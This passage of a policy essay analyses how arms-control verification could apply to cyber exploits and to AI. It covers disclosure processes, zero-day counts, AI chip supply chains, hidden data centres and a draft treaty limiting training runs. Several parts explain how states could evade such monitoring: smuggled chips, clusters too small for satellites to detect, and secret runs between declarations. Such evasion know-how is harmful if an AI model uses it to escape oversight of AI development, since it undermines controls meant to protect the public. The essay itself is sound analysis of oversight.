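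Most people in a cyber force do jobs other than finding flaws. Benincasa's list of personnel also includes operators, linguists, planners and legal advisers. When US Cyber Command's main force became fully operational in 2018, it had about 6,200 people in 133 teams, 68 of which were assigned to protect networks. A rival who knew all of this would still not know how many exploits the force could produce.

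Even an exact count of a state's researchers would leave a wide range for how many usable flaws they find. If 50 researchers each find one a year, the state gains 50 flaws, but if better tools raise that rate to four, the same staff would find 200. Budgets also leave a wide range. The RAND study for the Marine Corps estimated that keeping one cyber weapon working costs $5–15 million a year, so an annual budget of $150 million might support anywhere from 10 to 30 weapons.

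A government could easily get around a limit on staff by moving its researchers to a contractor or describing them as defenders. That description might well be true, since defenders look for flaws too. Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach?* mentions a cap on the number of hackers working for American and Russian intelligence, but only to illustrate how badly the nuclear model fits.

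Purchases look more promising because the buyer and the seller each have a record of every sale. Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 already report annually on the previous year's exports and imports of conventional weapons, according to the Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control*. If governments and exploit brokers reported these sales separately, an auditor could compare the two sets of figures.

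The auditor would miss any exploits a state developed itself and would have to rely on secretive brokers for information about the rest. The auditor also could not work out the number of exploits from spending, because prices are opaque. A government could also hire the person who found a flaw instead of buying it, or pay a company to do the hacking, which would give the government a capability without adding to its own stock. The use of such companies seems to be growing. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2025 was the first year in which Google attributed more exploited zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware, than to traditional state espionage groups.

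### Flaws that governments disclose

Some governments have a formal procedure for deciding which flaws to keep. The American one, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), dates from 2010, but the government kept its existence secret until 2014. Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how it works:

1. An agency that finds a zero-day sends a description to the VEP secretariat, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it.
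2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day. They have five days to say how either choice would affect their work.
3. If the agencies disagree, the members of a review board vote.
4. If the board decides on disclosure, the agency has seven business days to act. If the board decides to keep the flaw, it looks at the case again every year, or sooner if it learns that criminals or another state are using the same flaw.

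The government has said that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws that go through this review, but it did not give the numbers behind the percentage. The first public count, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, shows that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions, and the other ten were ones the board had decided to keep secret in earlier years.

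The count of 39 is not enough to work out how many flaws the government kept, because the total number reviewed is still secret. The table estimates the number kept from the 29 new submissions, using three possible disclosure rates. The last column multiplies that number by 6.9 years, RAND's estimate of an exploit's mean life, to give the stock the government would eventually hold if it kept that many every year.

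| Share of new submissions disclosed | Disclosed | Kept | Eventual stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 3 | 22 |
| 50% | 29 | 29 | 200 |
| 10% | 29 | 261 | about 1,800 |

The published figure is the same in every row. The only evidence for the first row is the government's own 90% claim, and nobody outside the government can check whether it held in 2023. If it did, the government kept about three new flaws that year and gave up ten old ones, so the reviewed part of its stock shrank. Because it gave up ten old flaws, the government must have held at least ten when the year began.

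Agencies also need not submit flaws for review if they bought them under a non-disclosure agreement or received them from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. A seller who wants to offer the same flaw to other customers would insist on a non-disclosure agreement. A government could therefore disclose 90% of the flaws it reviews and still keep most of the flaws it acquires secret.

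Many of the missing numbers exist. Agencies must tell the board how many flaws they have left out, and Congress receives a classified annual report on how many were submitted, excluded and disclosed. Two rival governments could exchange these totals at little risk, but they would find it harder to believe each other's. Software makers could confirm how many flaws the government had reported to them, if they knew which reports came from it, but not how many it had kept. The intelligence agencies do not collect figures on how many of the 39 disclosed flaws were patched.

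If a treaty rewarded a high disclosure rate, a government could raise its rate by disclosing many minor flaws it never wanted, or exploits that were about to stop working. This would help computer users a little without reducing the state's ability to attack.

Few other governments publish even this much. Benincasa describes a British equities process and a Dutch policy of "disclose, unless", which the Dutch government acknowledged in 2018. The Dutch keep individual decisions secret, and Britain has said little about outcomes. Most EU countries have not set out a framework for such decisions.

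Since September 2021, China has required companies that make network products to report flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. Officials may therefore know about a flaw before its maker has a patch ready. A measure based only on the state's own researchers would leave out this source of flaws. Counting the reports would show how many flaws officials could have seen, but not how many became exploits.

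The European Union introduced a narrower reporting rule on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in their product, and a detailed report within 72 hours. Both deadlines are shorter than New START's five days, so rapid notification is practical for software. But senior figures from more than 50 organisations warned in an open letter that the rule could create a real-time collection of unpatched flaws that many public bodies could access, even though the reports go to European authorities and not to a rival state.

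### Zero-days caught in use

Security companies can observe some zero-days without any government's cooperation, so their counts are the nearest public equivalent of national technical means. Google counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a public patch was available.

| Year | First published count | Count in Google's 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 97 | 100 |
| 2024 | 75 | 78 |
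| 2025 | 90 | 90 |

*A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) gives the first count for 2023, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025) gives the first count for 2024. Google later raised both counts as it learned of more past incidents. The corrections were small, but Google could still be missing many attacks, because an exploit that nobody ever catches will not appear in any revision.

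Attackers used 100 zero-days in 2025 if Google detects 90% of those used, or 300 if it detects 30%. The detection rate probably also differs between targets. Charrier and colleagues think their count of 14 for devices at the edge of a network, such as routers, is too low because most of these devices can't run the usual detection software. Browser flaws made up less than 10% of the total, which they attribute partly to better browser security and partly to attackers hiding their work better.

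Figures for individual countries are even less reliable. Google's analysts linked at least 12 exploited zero-days to Chinese espionage groups in 2023, five in 2024 and at least ten in 2025. They linked five to North Korea in 2024 and none in 2025. Neither country's ability to find flaws is likely to have changed that much from one year to the next. SecurityWeek's *Google* notes that fewer than half of the 90 cases in 2025 had a known culprit, so the rest may include some from North Korea.

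These counts can also rise without any increase in capability. Several of the attacks Google found in 2025 chained three or more flaws to break into a single phone, and each flaw added one to the total. As makers improve the security of their products, attackers may need more flaws to achieve the same result.

For arms control, the bigger weakness is that the counts cover use, not possession. A state that saved 200 exploits for a war and used none would score zero. Any state can lower its score by attacking less often, by relying on flaws for which many organisations have not installed the available patches, or by leaving the work to a spyware company. Still, a count of ten proves that a state had at least ten exploits, which is a firmer minimum than any budget can provide.

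### From production rate to stock

Suppose intelligence analysts combined these clues and concluded that a state keeps 20 to 80 new exploits a year. They would estimate its stock by multiplying this rate by the exploits' mean lifetime, but the earlier studies and the six-month illustration give very different values for that lifetime.

| Mean life of an exploit | Stock at 20 a year | Stock at 80 a year |
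|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10 | 40 |
| 1,115 days | 61 | 244 |
| 6.9 years | 138 | 552 |

The highest estimate is 55 times the lowest because the production rate is uncertain by a factor of four, the lifetime is uncertain by a factor of about 14, and the two are multiplied. Under a treaty ceiling of 100, half of these estimates would put the state in compliance and half in violation. Even if analysts knew the rate was exactly 20, they could not tell whether the state was complying.

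Estimates of how fast a state finds flaws and how long those flaws last may well be wrong in the same direction. A state with excellent researchers probably finds more flaws than its rivals expect, and ones that others take longer to rediscover. If the true rate is twice the estimate and the true lifetime is three times the estimate, the state's stock of flaws will be six times as large as analysts think.

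The calculation also requires production to have been steady for several exploit lifetimes. Suppose exploits last 6.9 years on average and a state with 138 of them doubles its output from 20 a year to 40. It would have about 157 after one year and eventually 276. The doubling would show in the flow of new exploits long before it had much effect on the stock. Flow figures may therefore be better for warning of a build-up than for measuring an arsenal, as long as the counting method stays the same and the state does not know which signs to hide.

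For the same reason, a verified limit on production would take time to have an effect. If a state with 138 long-lived exploits stopped acquiring new ones, it would still have about 67 after five years. If exploits lasted only six months, almost none would be left after two years.

### Rating states instead of counting weapons

HCSS's *Cyber Arms Watch*, a project of the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, does not try to estimate numbers at all. It rates the offensive cyber capabilities of 60 states on two scales of six levels each:

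- The declared rating depends on what a government has disclosed in strategies, doctrines, official statements and reports that it allowed the media to publish. The lowest level means no official sign of an offensive capability.
- The perceived rating depends on what outsiders can find out from other governments' assessments, industry reports, indictments, sanctions, leaks and past operations.

HCSS then combines the two ratings in a transparency index. A state that admits to very little but has a long record of attacks would have a wide gap between its ratings. This roughly resembles how New START's parties compared each other's declarations with their own intelligence, and the rated states don't have to reveal any secrets because all the material is public.

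But the levels only rank states. A state that moves up one level has not necessarily doubled its output or stock, and its arsenal could grow tenfold without a change in level. The perceived rating also depends heavily on which operations have become known, so a careful state will look weaker than a careless one. A government can raise its declared rating by publishing a doctrine, without revealing anything that others could verify. HCSS compares cyber arms control today with nuclear arms control in the 1950s, when states had to guess at each other's overall strength. Its ratings may improve such guesses about cyber capabilities, but they could not support a numerical limit.

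### Governing disclosure, weapons or use

Benincasa draws the conclusion that governments should give up on counting and work on disclosure. Cyber capabilities, he argues, are combinations of people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation, so there is no single object to limit. Governments can still influence how many flaws remain secret. He recommends that European states:

- give researchers who report flaws in good faith legal protection, preferably in statute
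- fund the offices that handle such reports
- say publicly whether they normally disclose the flaws their own agencies hold

A government can do all of this without waiting for a treaty, and every patch also protects people in other countries. Benincasa accepts that even if every flaw were disclosed, attackers could still get in other ways, such as by tricking employees or exploiting badly configured systems. His plan also gives a rival no assurance about which flaws a state has kept secret, so it would not replace arms control between governments that distrust each other.

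In 2018, the international relations scholar Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni argued more optimistically that a convention limiting the development and use of cyber weapons was feasible. She thought the usual objections about verification and rapid technical change were serious but surmountable, since states had overcome comparable obstacles with other weapons. She also disputed the common view that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace. If defence is stronger, states have less to lose by accepting limits. Clear rules would also help deterrence, because governments would know which acts called for a response.

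Her convention would cover only state-directed attacks intended to cause serious harm, such as injury, death or major damage to critical infrastructure. It would exclude espionage. This makes agreement easier, since few governments would promise to stop spying, but it creates a large gap in any limit on stocks or production. Because the same exploit can be used for espionage or attack, a state could keep as many zero-days as it liked and say that they were all for intelligence work.

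Helene Pleil, Thomas Reinhold and Christian Reuter reached a more pessimistic view of verification in 2023, after reviewing the literature and interviewing experts. Pleil told Computer Weekly that neither controls on cyber weapons nor any other technological regulation of cyberspace would work, because verification would be too intrusive. She said states should ban certain actions instead.

A ban on certain attacks avoids the need to count capabilities, and a blackout or a poisoned water supply would be hard to hide. Enforcing the ban would still require establishing who was responsible. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers behind more than half of 2025's known zero-days, which suggests that attribution could often fail, although governments would investigate a major attack far more thoroughly than a routine case of spying. A ban also gives no warning before an attack.

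On present evidence, Pleil and her colleagues are right about numerical limits, because none of the available measures could show that a state was below a ceiling on exploits. But their conclusion goes too far if it rules out every exchange of figures. Governments that reported how many flaws they had reviewed, disclosed, kept and left out of review would at least have to explain any sudden change, even if nobody could verify the totals.

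### When AI models find the flaws

AI is changing both how quickly states find flaws and how long those flaws remain usable. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI has measurably affected the pace at which people discover and exploit flaws. Healey and Daniel argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that the coming surge of flaws calls for changes to the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). If a state found flaws three times as fast but each lasted a third as long, its stock would stay the same size but turn over three times as quickly. Staff numbers would then be even less informative than they are now.

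AI could also provide a new way to observe production, because a provider that runs a model on its own computers can record who used it, what code they gave it and which flaws it found. In April 2026, only the 40 members of Project Glasswing could use Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of zero-days in testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to members of an access programme that month. With so few users, a provider could in principle report how many flaws its model had found and ask each user how many they had disclosed.

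The US government has begun to collect information of this kind for defence. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told the Treasury to work with other agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws (Mayer Brown, 2026). The clearinghouse, known as Gold Eagle, depends on companies volunteering newly discovered flaws and details of how their models behave. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) warns that companies may withhold this information without legal protection. Because the NSA also uses zero-days for spying, a rival government might see the clearinghouse as a source of exploits as much as a way to get rid of them.

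For the same reason, a state would be reluctant to look for zero-days with a model run by a company in a rival country, since its requests would reveal which software it was interested in. It could use a domestic provider or install a model on its own secure network, and the foreign company would have no record of the work. Even a cooperative provider sees only its own customers' activity. In May 2026, The Next Web reported that a criminal group had used AI to find a zero-day and had planned to exploit it on a large scale. Google helped stop the attack and did not believe its Gemini model was involved, but that did not identify the model the group had used.

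Anyone can download an openly released model and run it on private computers, where no provider keeps a record of the code it examines or the flaws it finds. As these models get closer in capability to the best restricted ones, the share of exploit production that provider records could cover shrinks.

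## AI chips: accounting for production and location

An AI model is a file that its holder can copy in minutes, but training an advanced one takes thousands of specialised chips, which someone has to make, ship, install and power. Like the missiles that left Votkinsk, each chip can carry a serial number, and a few companies make nearly all the chips. Counting them could limit how much training anyone does in secret, though it cannot show what a model is able to do. The limit would hold only if inspectors knew about almost all the chips, and companies have already installed millions of them at sites that no public list includes.

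### Where to count

A finished AI chip combines three main components. Logic wafers do the calculating, high-bandwidth memory feeds them data at high speed, and advanced packaging joins the two, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry. Each component comes from very few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten argue in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that this concentration makes it feasible to follow every new chip from the factory to the building where it will run.

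| Stage | Who does it | What a count would show |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML, in the Netherlands | How much advanced chipmaking capacity exists |
| Logic wafers | TSMC, in Taiwan, with about 90% of advanced production | Output of all advanced chips, most of them not for AI |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | How many AI chips the memory could supply |
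| Advanced packaging | Mainly TSMC | Nearly every leading AI chip, as a single object |
| Server assembly | Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo and others | Who first buys the chips |
| Installation | Data centre owners | Where the chips end up |

The packaging plant looks like the best place to count AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of its main advanced packaging process in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. An inspector counting logic wafers would mostly count parts for phones and other products. At the packaging plant, almost everything on the line is an AI chip, and the chips' large memory makes them easy to recognise.

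Factories make an AI chip's logic about 16 weeks before the chip ships and package it about eight weeks before. A sudden rise in output would therefore be visible at the packaging plant about eight weeks before the extra chips left the supplier.

Inspectors would also have to count the chips that fail. Suppose a plant takes in parts for 10,000 chips and reports 9,300 good ones and 700 rejects. If only 500 failed, the plant would have 200 undeclared working chips. This resembles the accounting problem at a nuclear reprocessing plant, except that inspectors can count rejected chips one by one.

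Production capacity changes much faster than it did at missile factories. Industry estimates put TSMC's packaging capacity at 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. A declaration that was accurate at the end of 2024 would have understated capacity by almost half at the end of 2025.

Chips also improve, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines one unit as the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 and counts Google's TPUv7 as about 2.3. Replacing 100 old chips with 100 better ones would therefore raise a party's total, which did not happen with missiles under New START. Going by the figures in Voronoi's *Ranked*, the five main suppliers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or roughly 100,000 every two days.

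### Three tasks for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement has to be under control. This gives inspectors three tasks:

- **Stop misuse of monitored chips.** Inspectors and instruments check what the chips are computing, which is a large subject of its own. If doubts remain, someone can cut the power to the whole building.
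- **Bring every new chip under monitoring.** Inspectors follow chips from fabrication to a registered site. If they can't follow the output of a factory, production there stops.
- **Find existing chips that nobody has declared.** This task has no comparable last resort, because nobody can switch off a data centre they have not found.

Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight earlier proposals by task and found that the proposals focused more on misuse of monitored chips than on either of the other two tasks.

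If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, at the start of the agreement. But as with counting missiles at the factory gate, this tracking would not reveal any chips that the baseline had missed.

The analysis covers only what is technically possible. It leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which is a serious omission for a treaty between rivals. An American search for hidden chips in Texas would reassure Beijing only if Beijing could verify that the search was honest.

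### A balance sheet for 20 million chips

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how much of the existing chip stock outsiders can already account for. They put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but this figure appears to be in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips would be different. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a similar total.

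| | Millions |
|---|---|
| **World total, around the end of 2025** | **20.2** |
| Owner: a named company | 15.7 |
| Owner: Chinese customers as a group | 1.1 |
| Owner: others, some of them unknown | 3.4 |
| Location: in a catalogued facility (15%) | 3.0 |
| Location: not in the catalogue (85%) | 17.2 |

The owner rows and the location rows each break down the same 20.2 million chips. Even if every chip in the catalogue belongs to a named company, at least 12.7 million others have a named owner but no listed location. For most of these, inspectors could probably ask the owner where they are. Microsoft, for example, knows where its data centres are, and a treaty could require it to disclose their locations.

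Chips with no traced owner are a smaller group, and most of them are probably not hidden either. Epoch AI's *Methodology* suggests that dozens of smaller cloud companies may own the majority of the untraced Nvidia chips. Others belong to "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States promote but companies usually own. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million chips would still be unaccounted for after more work, and they treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

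That limit seems too low if a government is doing the hiding. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Their share was more than 14 million H100-equivalents, and 1% of that would fill a very large secret site. Chinese officials would therefore have good reason to worry about chips whose owners are publicly known.

Ownership records can also be wrong about where chips are. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% confidence interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the smuggling has been detected. Most of these chips seem to have passed through server assemblers or small Asian cloud companies, so sales records may still place them outside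 China. The 1.1 million in the balance sheet excludes smuggled chips.

According to press reports that Epoch AI quotes, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's own check of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 or so went to China. The gap closely resembles material unaccounted for at a nuclear plant, except that it can't be put down to measurement error, as a few missing kilograms of plutonium often can.

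Comparing two countries' trade records can reveal gaps in reporting without an inspection. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

The catalogue of sites has grown quickly from its original 13 large American data centres. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The world total was growing too, and at the late-2025 rate of shipments it would have passed about 31 million H100-equivalents by August. Above that total, the 56% outside the catalogue would be larger than the 17.2 million that were missing before.

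The missing sites are mostly smaller or more obscure. Epoch AI says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that some appear in no news story, rumour or database, and that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing.

### What a satellite can see

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, by their cooling equipment. The computers at a site of that size would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

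Smaller sites are harder to spot, and they can still do a lot of training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP). The last column gives the paper's estimate of how long a cluster of each size would take to reach that limit.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What the cooling looks like | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
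|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large industrial plant | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers, odd for the size of building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioners on a 12-metre container | 117 days |
| 16 | 0.016 MW | Nothing distinctive | 2 years |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore finish a prohibited run in under two weeks while looking like part of a hotel. No realistic schedule of declarations would catch such a run, so inspectors have to find the cluster before the run starts.

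The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single experiment, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite pictures. In its test, the program found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may well do better than a public program tested on so few small sites. But nobody had tried to disguise the sites in the test, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a state tried to hide them.

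The satellite limit also depends on power rather than computing, so more computing fits under it as chips become more efficient. Based on Epoch AI's figures, 10 megawatts of computing equipment would run about 6,800 H100s, or enough of the newer chips used at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to equal about 8,600 H100s.

Electricity records are also less useful for finding small data centres. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and inspectors could visit all of them. It has 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, but millions of other commercial customers also use about 0.1 megawatts. Sales records, building permits and whistleblowers can point to sites that satellites miss, but a small site employs few people and leaves few documents.

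Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because better training methods keep reducing the computing a dangerous model needs. If the smallest cluster that could break the agreement shrinks from 10,000 to 1,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors at registered data centres still watch the same chips and monitors at the factories still follow the same production lines, although both have more potential violators to worry about. Search teams, however, have to find sites a tenth as large among many more buildings. Secret chip factories would eventually become easier to build too, but they would still be bigger than the data centres that inspectors were already failing to find.

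### The rules in the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published their draft agreement in November 2025. It is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks, until it can be done safely. The researchers accept that governments do not yet have the will to sign it. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a new technical body would run it day to day.

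It sets three limits on training:

- No one may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- No one may use more than 10^23 FLOP for further training of a model that already exists.
- Anyone planning a run above 10^22 FLOP must report it first and get approval.

The chip rules are meant to make these limits enforceable. Any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity, or more memory than 16 H100s, must be in a registered and monitored facility. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, work together or have a fast enough connection, so three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would be over the limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which few individuals would spend. That many chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24.

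| What a party must do | When |
|---|---|
| Submit a register of clusters, with the location, type, number and connections of the chips, and serial numbers where available | Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect |
| Update the register | At least every 90 days |
| Give notice of a plan to move AI chips | At least 14 days before, and wait for approval |
| Remove broken or surplus chips from the register | Only after monitors certify their destruction |

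These rules are stricter than New START's, which allowed a party to move a missile and report it up to five days later. Here, the chips cannot be moved until the technical body agrees. The advance notice matters more than the 90-day register because suppliers shipped enough chips in the last quarter of 2025 to increase the world's stock by more than 25%.

The first register would be the hardest part. MIRI's search plan starts with the largest clusters, which hold most of the chips:

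1. On the first day, monitors go to every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents.
2. By day 10, they cover those above 1,000.
3. By day 100, they cover those above 100.
4. Clusters between 16 and 100 take until the end of the second year.

But the draft treaty text requires a complete register of all clusters within 120 days. On the plan's own timetable, many small clusters would still be missing from the baseline when the parties declared it complete. A phased deadline would allow more accurate declarations, but Scher and colleagues warn that it would also give states more time to hide chips.

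Monitors would track new chips through fabrication, memory, testing, packaging and assembly until they were installed in a registered cluster. Any factory that monitors could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other but not to outsiders. Selling chipmaking equipment, even to another member, would require unanimous approval from the governing council, because a country could join, build up its factories and then leave.

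The council could also cap annual production of AI chips. If the cap were 4 million H100-equivalents a year and chips lasted four years on average, the world's stock would settle at 16 million H100-equivalents, which is the annual cap multiplied by the average lifespan. The cap would have to be in H100-equivalents because a cap on the number of chips would let computing capacity rise with each new design.

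Even so, the agreement leaves a short breakout time, because a party that cheated openly would already have the chips. Scher and colleagues say that if states scrapped the chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they rely on the other members to react quickly.

### Old chips, new factories and the states that host them

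Old chips are worth tracking even if new production soon dwarfs them. Some critics call this a waste of effort because production is growing so fast, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, not on their share of the total. They are right, because a hidden cluster trains just as fast however many chips others own. Hidden chips wear out within years, unlike plutonium. But if 660,000 H100-equivalents stayed hidden and lasted four years on average, about 243,000 would still work after four years, enough for 24 clusters, each near the smallest size that satellites can detect.

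China's own chip industry is a harder problem. Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. That was only about 3% of the main suppliers' total, but it could fill 13 clusters of 10,000, so monitoring TSMC alone would not be enough. China would have to admit monitors to its own factories or stop making AI chips. Admitting American monitors would be a large concession, because China can't freely buy the best American chips and these factories make the replacements. Secret factories are a smaller worry for now, since Koopmanschap and Barten judge advanced chipmaking too large and complex to hide.

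Civilian use makes every step more intrusive. Most AI chips run cloud services, search engines, advertising systems and chatbots, so inspectors would work in commercial buildings that hold customers' data. They would also have a great many sites to cover, because the limit of 16 H100-equivalents would apply even to clusters at universities and small companies. By comparison, the IAEA monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities. The draft would move small clusters into larger shared sites, where their owners could still use them remotely.

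In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, AI chips are widely integrated into the economy but fairly easy to distinguish from other chips. This makes them more like warships, which states have managed to limit, than like software. The comparison holds only for the hardware, because a chip looks the same whether it is used to answer customers' questions or to train a prohibited model.

Other states could also use the register to choose targets. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in keeping chips at a few known sites, where other states could more easily monitor and disable them, but a government that distrusted its rivals would see this as a reason to leave some chips off the register.

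The best places to count chips are in countries that would not govern the agreement. The governing council would start with only the United States and China, each with a veto, while much of the monitoring would take place in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Any of the three could delay the system by refusing access, and could ask for a lot in return for granting it. The draft allows the council to add members with special leverage over AI, which might satisfy the South Koreans and the Dutch.

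Taiwan is a much harder case because Beijing claims it as Chinese territory. Scher and colleagues cite a nuclear precedent in which Taiwan, though not a party to the NPT, accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement for chips would be far more demanding. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and it would have to open its most valuable factories to a body whose decisions China could veto, and accept production limits that China had helped to set.

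## AI training runs: monitoring what the chips compute

Even a perfect register of chips shows only what a data centre could compute. Chips are a form of production capacity, and the computation they perform is a flow that depends on how long they run:

computation = number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × time

Daley uses the example of an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training might use 40% of that. A site with 100,000 H100s would then complete 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second and reach the limit in about 29 days. Six such runs would fit between one half-yearly declaration and the next, and both lists would show the same 100,000 chips whether the site had done six secret runs or none. (The training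 times that Scher and colleagues give in their draft agreement imply about two and a half times as much work from each chip. At that speed, the run would take 12 days.)

Inspectors would probably have to find out what the chips were doing between declarations, because capping the size of each site might not keep training runs below the limit. At 40% utilisation, a site needs about 16,000 H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP in half a year, so a cap of 15,000 would be enough if sites could not work together. But Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that developers are getting better at spreading one run over several data centres. The cap would also require Google alone to split its about 5 million H100-equivalents among more than 300 sites.

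### Accounting for chip-hours

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification at a known data centre into two tasks. Inspectors first check that the operator did the work it declared, and then that the chips did nothing else. One way to do the second is compute accounting, in which the operator adds up the chip time that inspectors have verified and shows that too little is left for a violation.

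In half a year, 100,000 chips provide 438 million chip-hours. One run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 69 million of them, or 16%, so inspectors would have to account for at least 84% of the chip-hours to rule out such a run, which seems manageable. Under the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, however, a prohibited run would use only 0.16%, and no realistic accounts would be that exact. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty at large reprocessing plants.

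Even honest accounts can have large gaps. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so an operator might declare a run of 10^25 FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. If every declared run had a gap that size, a third of the chips' work would be unexplained, about twice as much as the secret run would need. Inspectors would have to know how much repetition is normal for each kind of work.

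### Cameras, inspectors and slow cables

Resident inspectors and cameras are the most familiar option. Scher and Thiergart estimate that inspectors could have cameras inside data centres in less than a year, and guards at the gates in less than two, on the model of the START treaty. Cameras pointed at the racks would show whether anyone had removed, added or tampered with chips, but not what the chips were computing.

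Inspectors could find out what the chips compute by reading the code. This needs hardly any new technology, but a government might guard its AI code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons. Scher and Thiergart think that, in general, more access can make up for less mature technology.

They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Large training runs link thousands of chips that constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a few dozen to a few hundred chips can answer users' questions efficiently. An operator could therefore divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still run a chatbot but would share data too slowly to train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment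 without seeing any code, and to cheat, the operator would have to rewire the building in front of the cameras.

Limiting the chips' connection speeds reduces the capacity for training without removing any chips, and Scher and Thiergart think this measure could be ready within a year. But it would also hinder permitted work that moves a lot of data, such as video processing, and might stop working if developers learned to train models over slower connections.

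The staff are another source of information. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Any of these people might report a violation or reveal one in an interview. But a government could use a small, carefully chosen team for a secret run, and it may need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

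### What the power supply reveals

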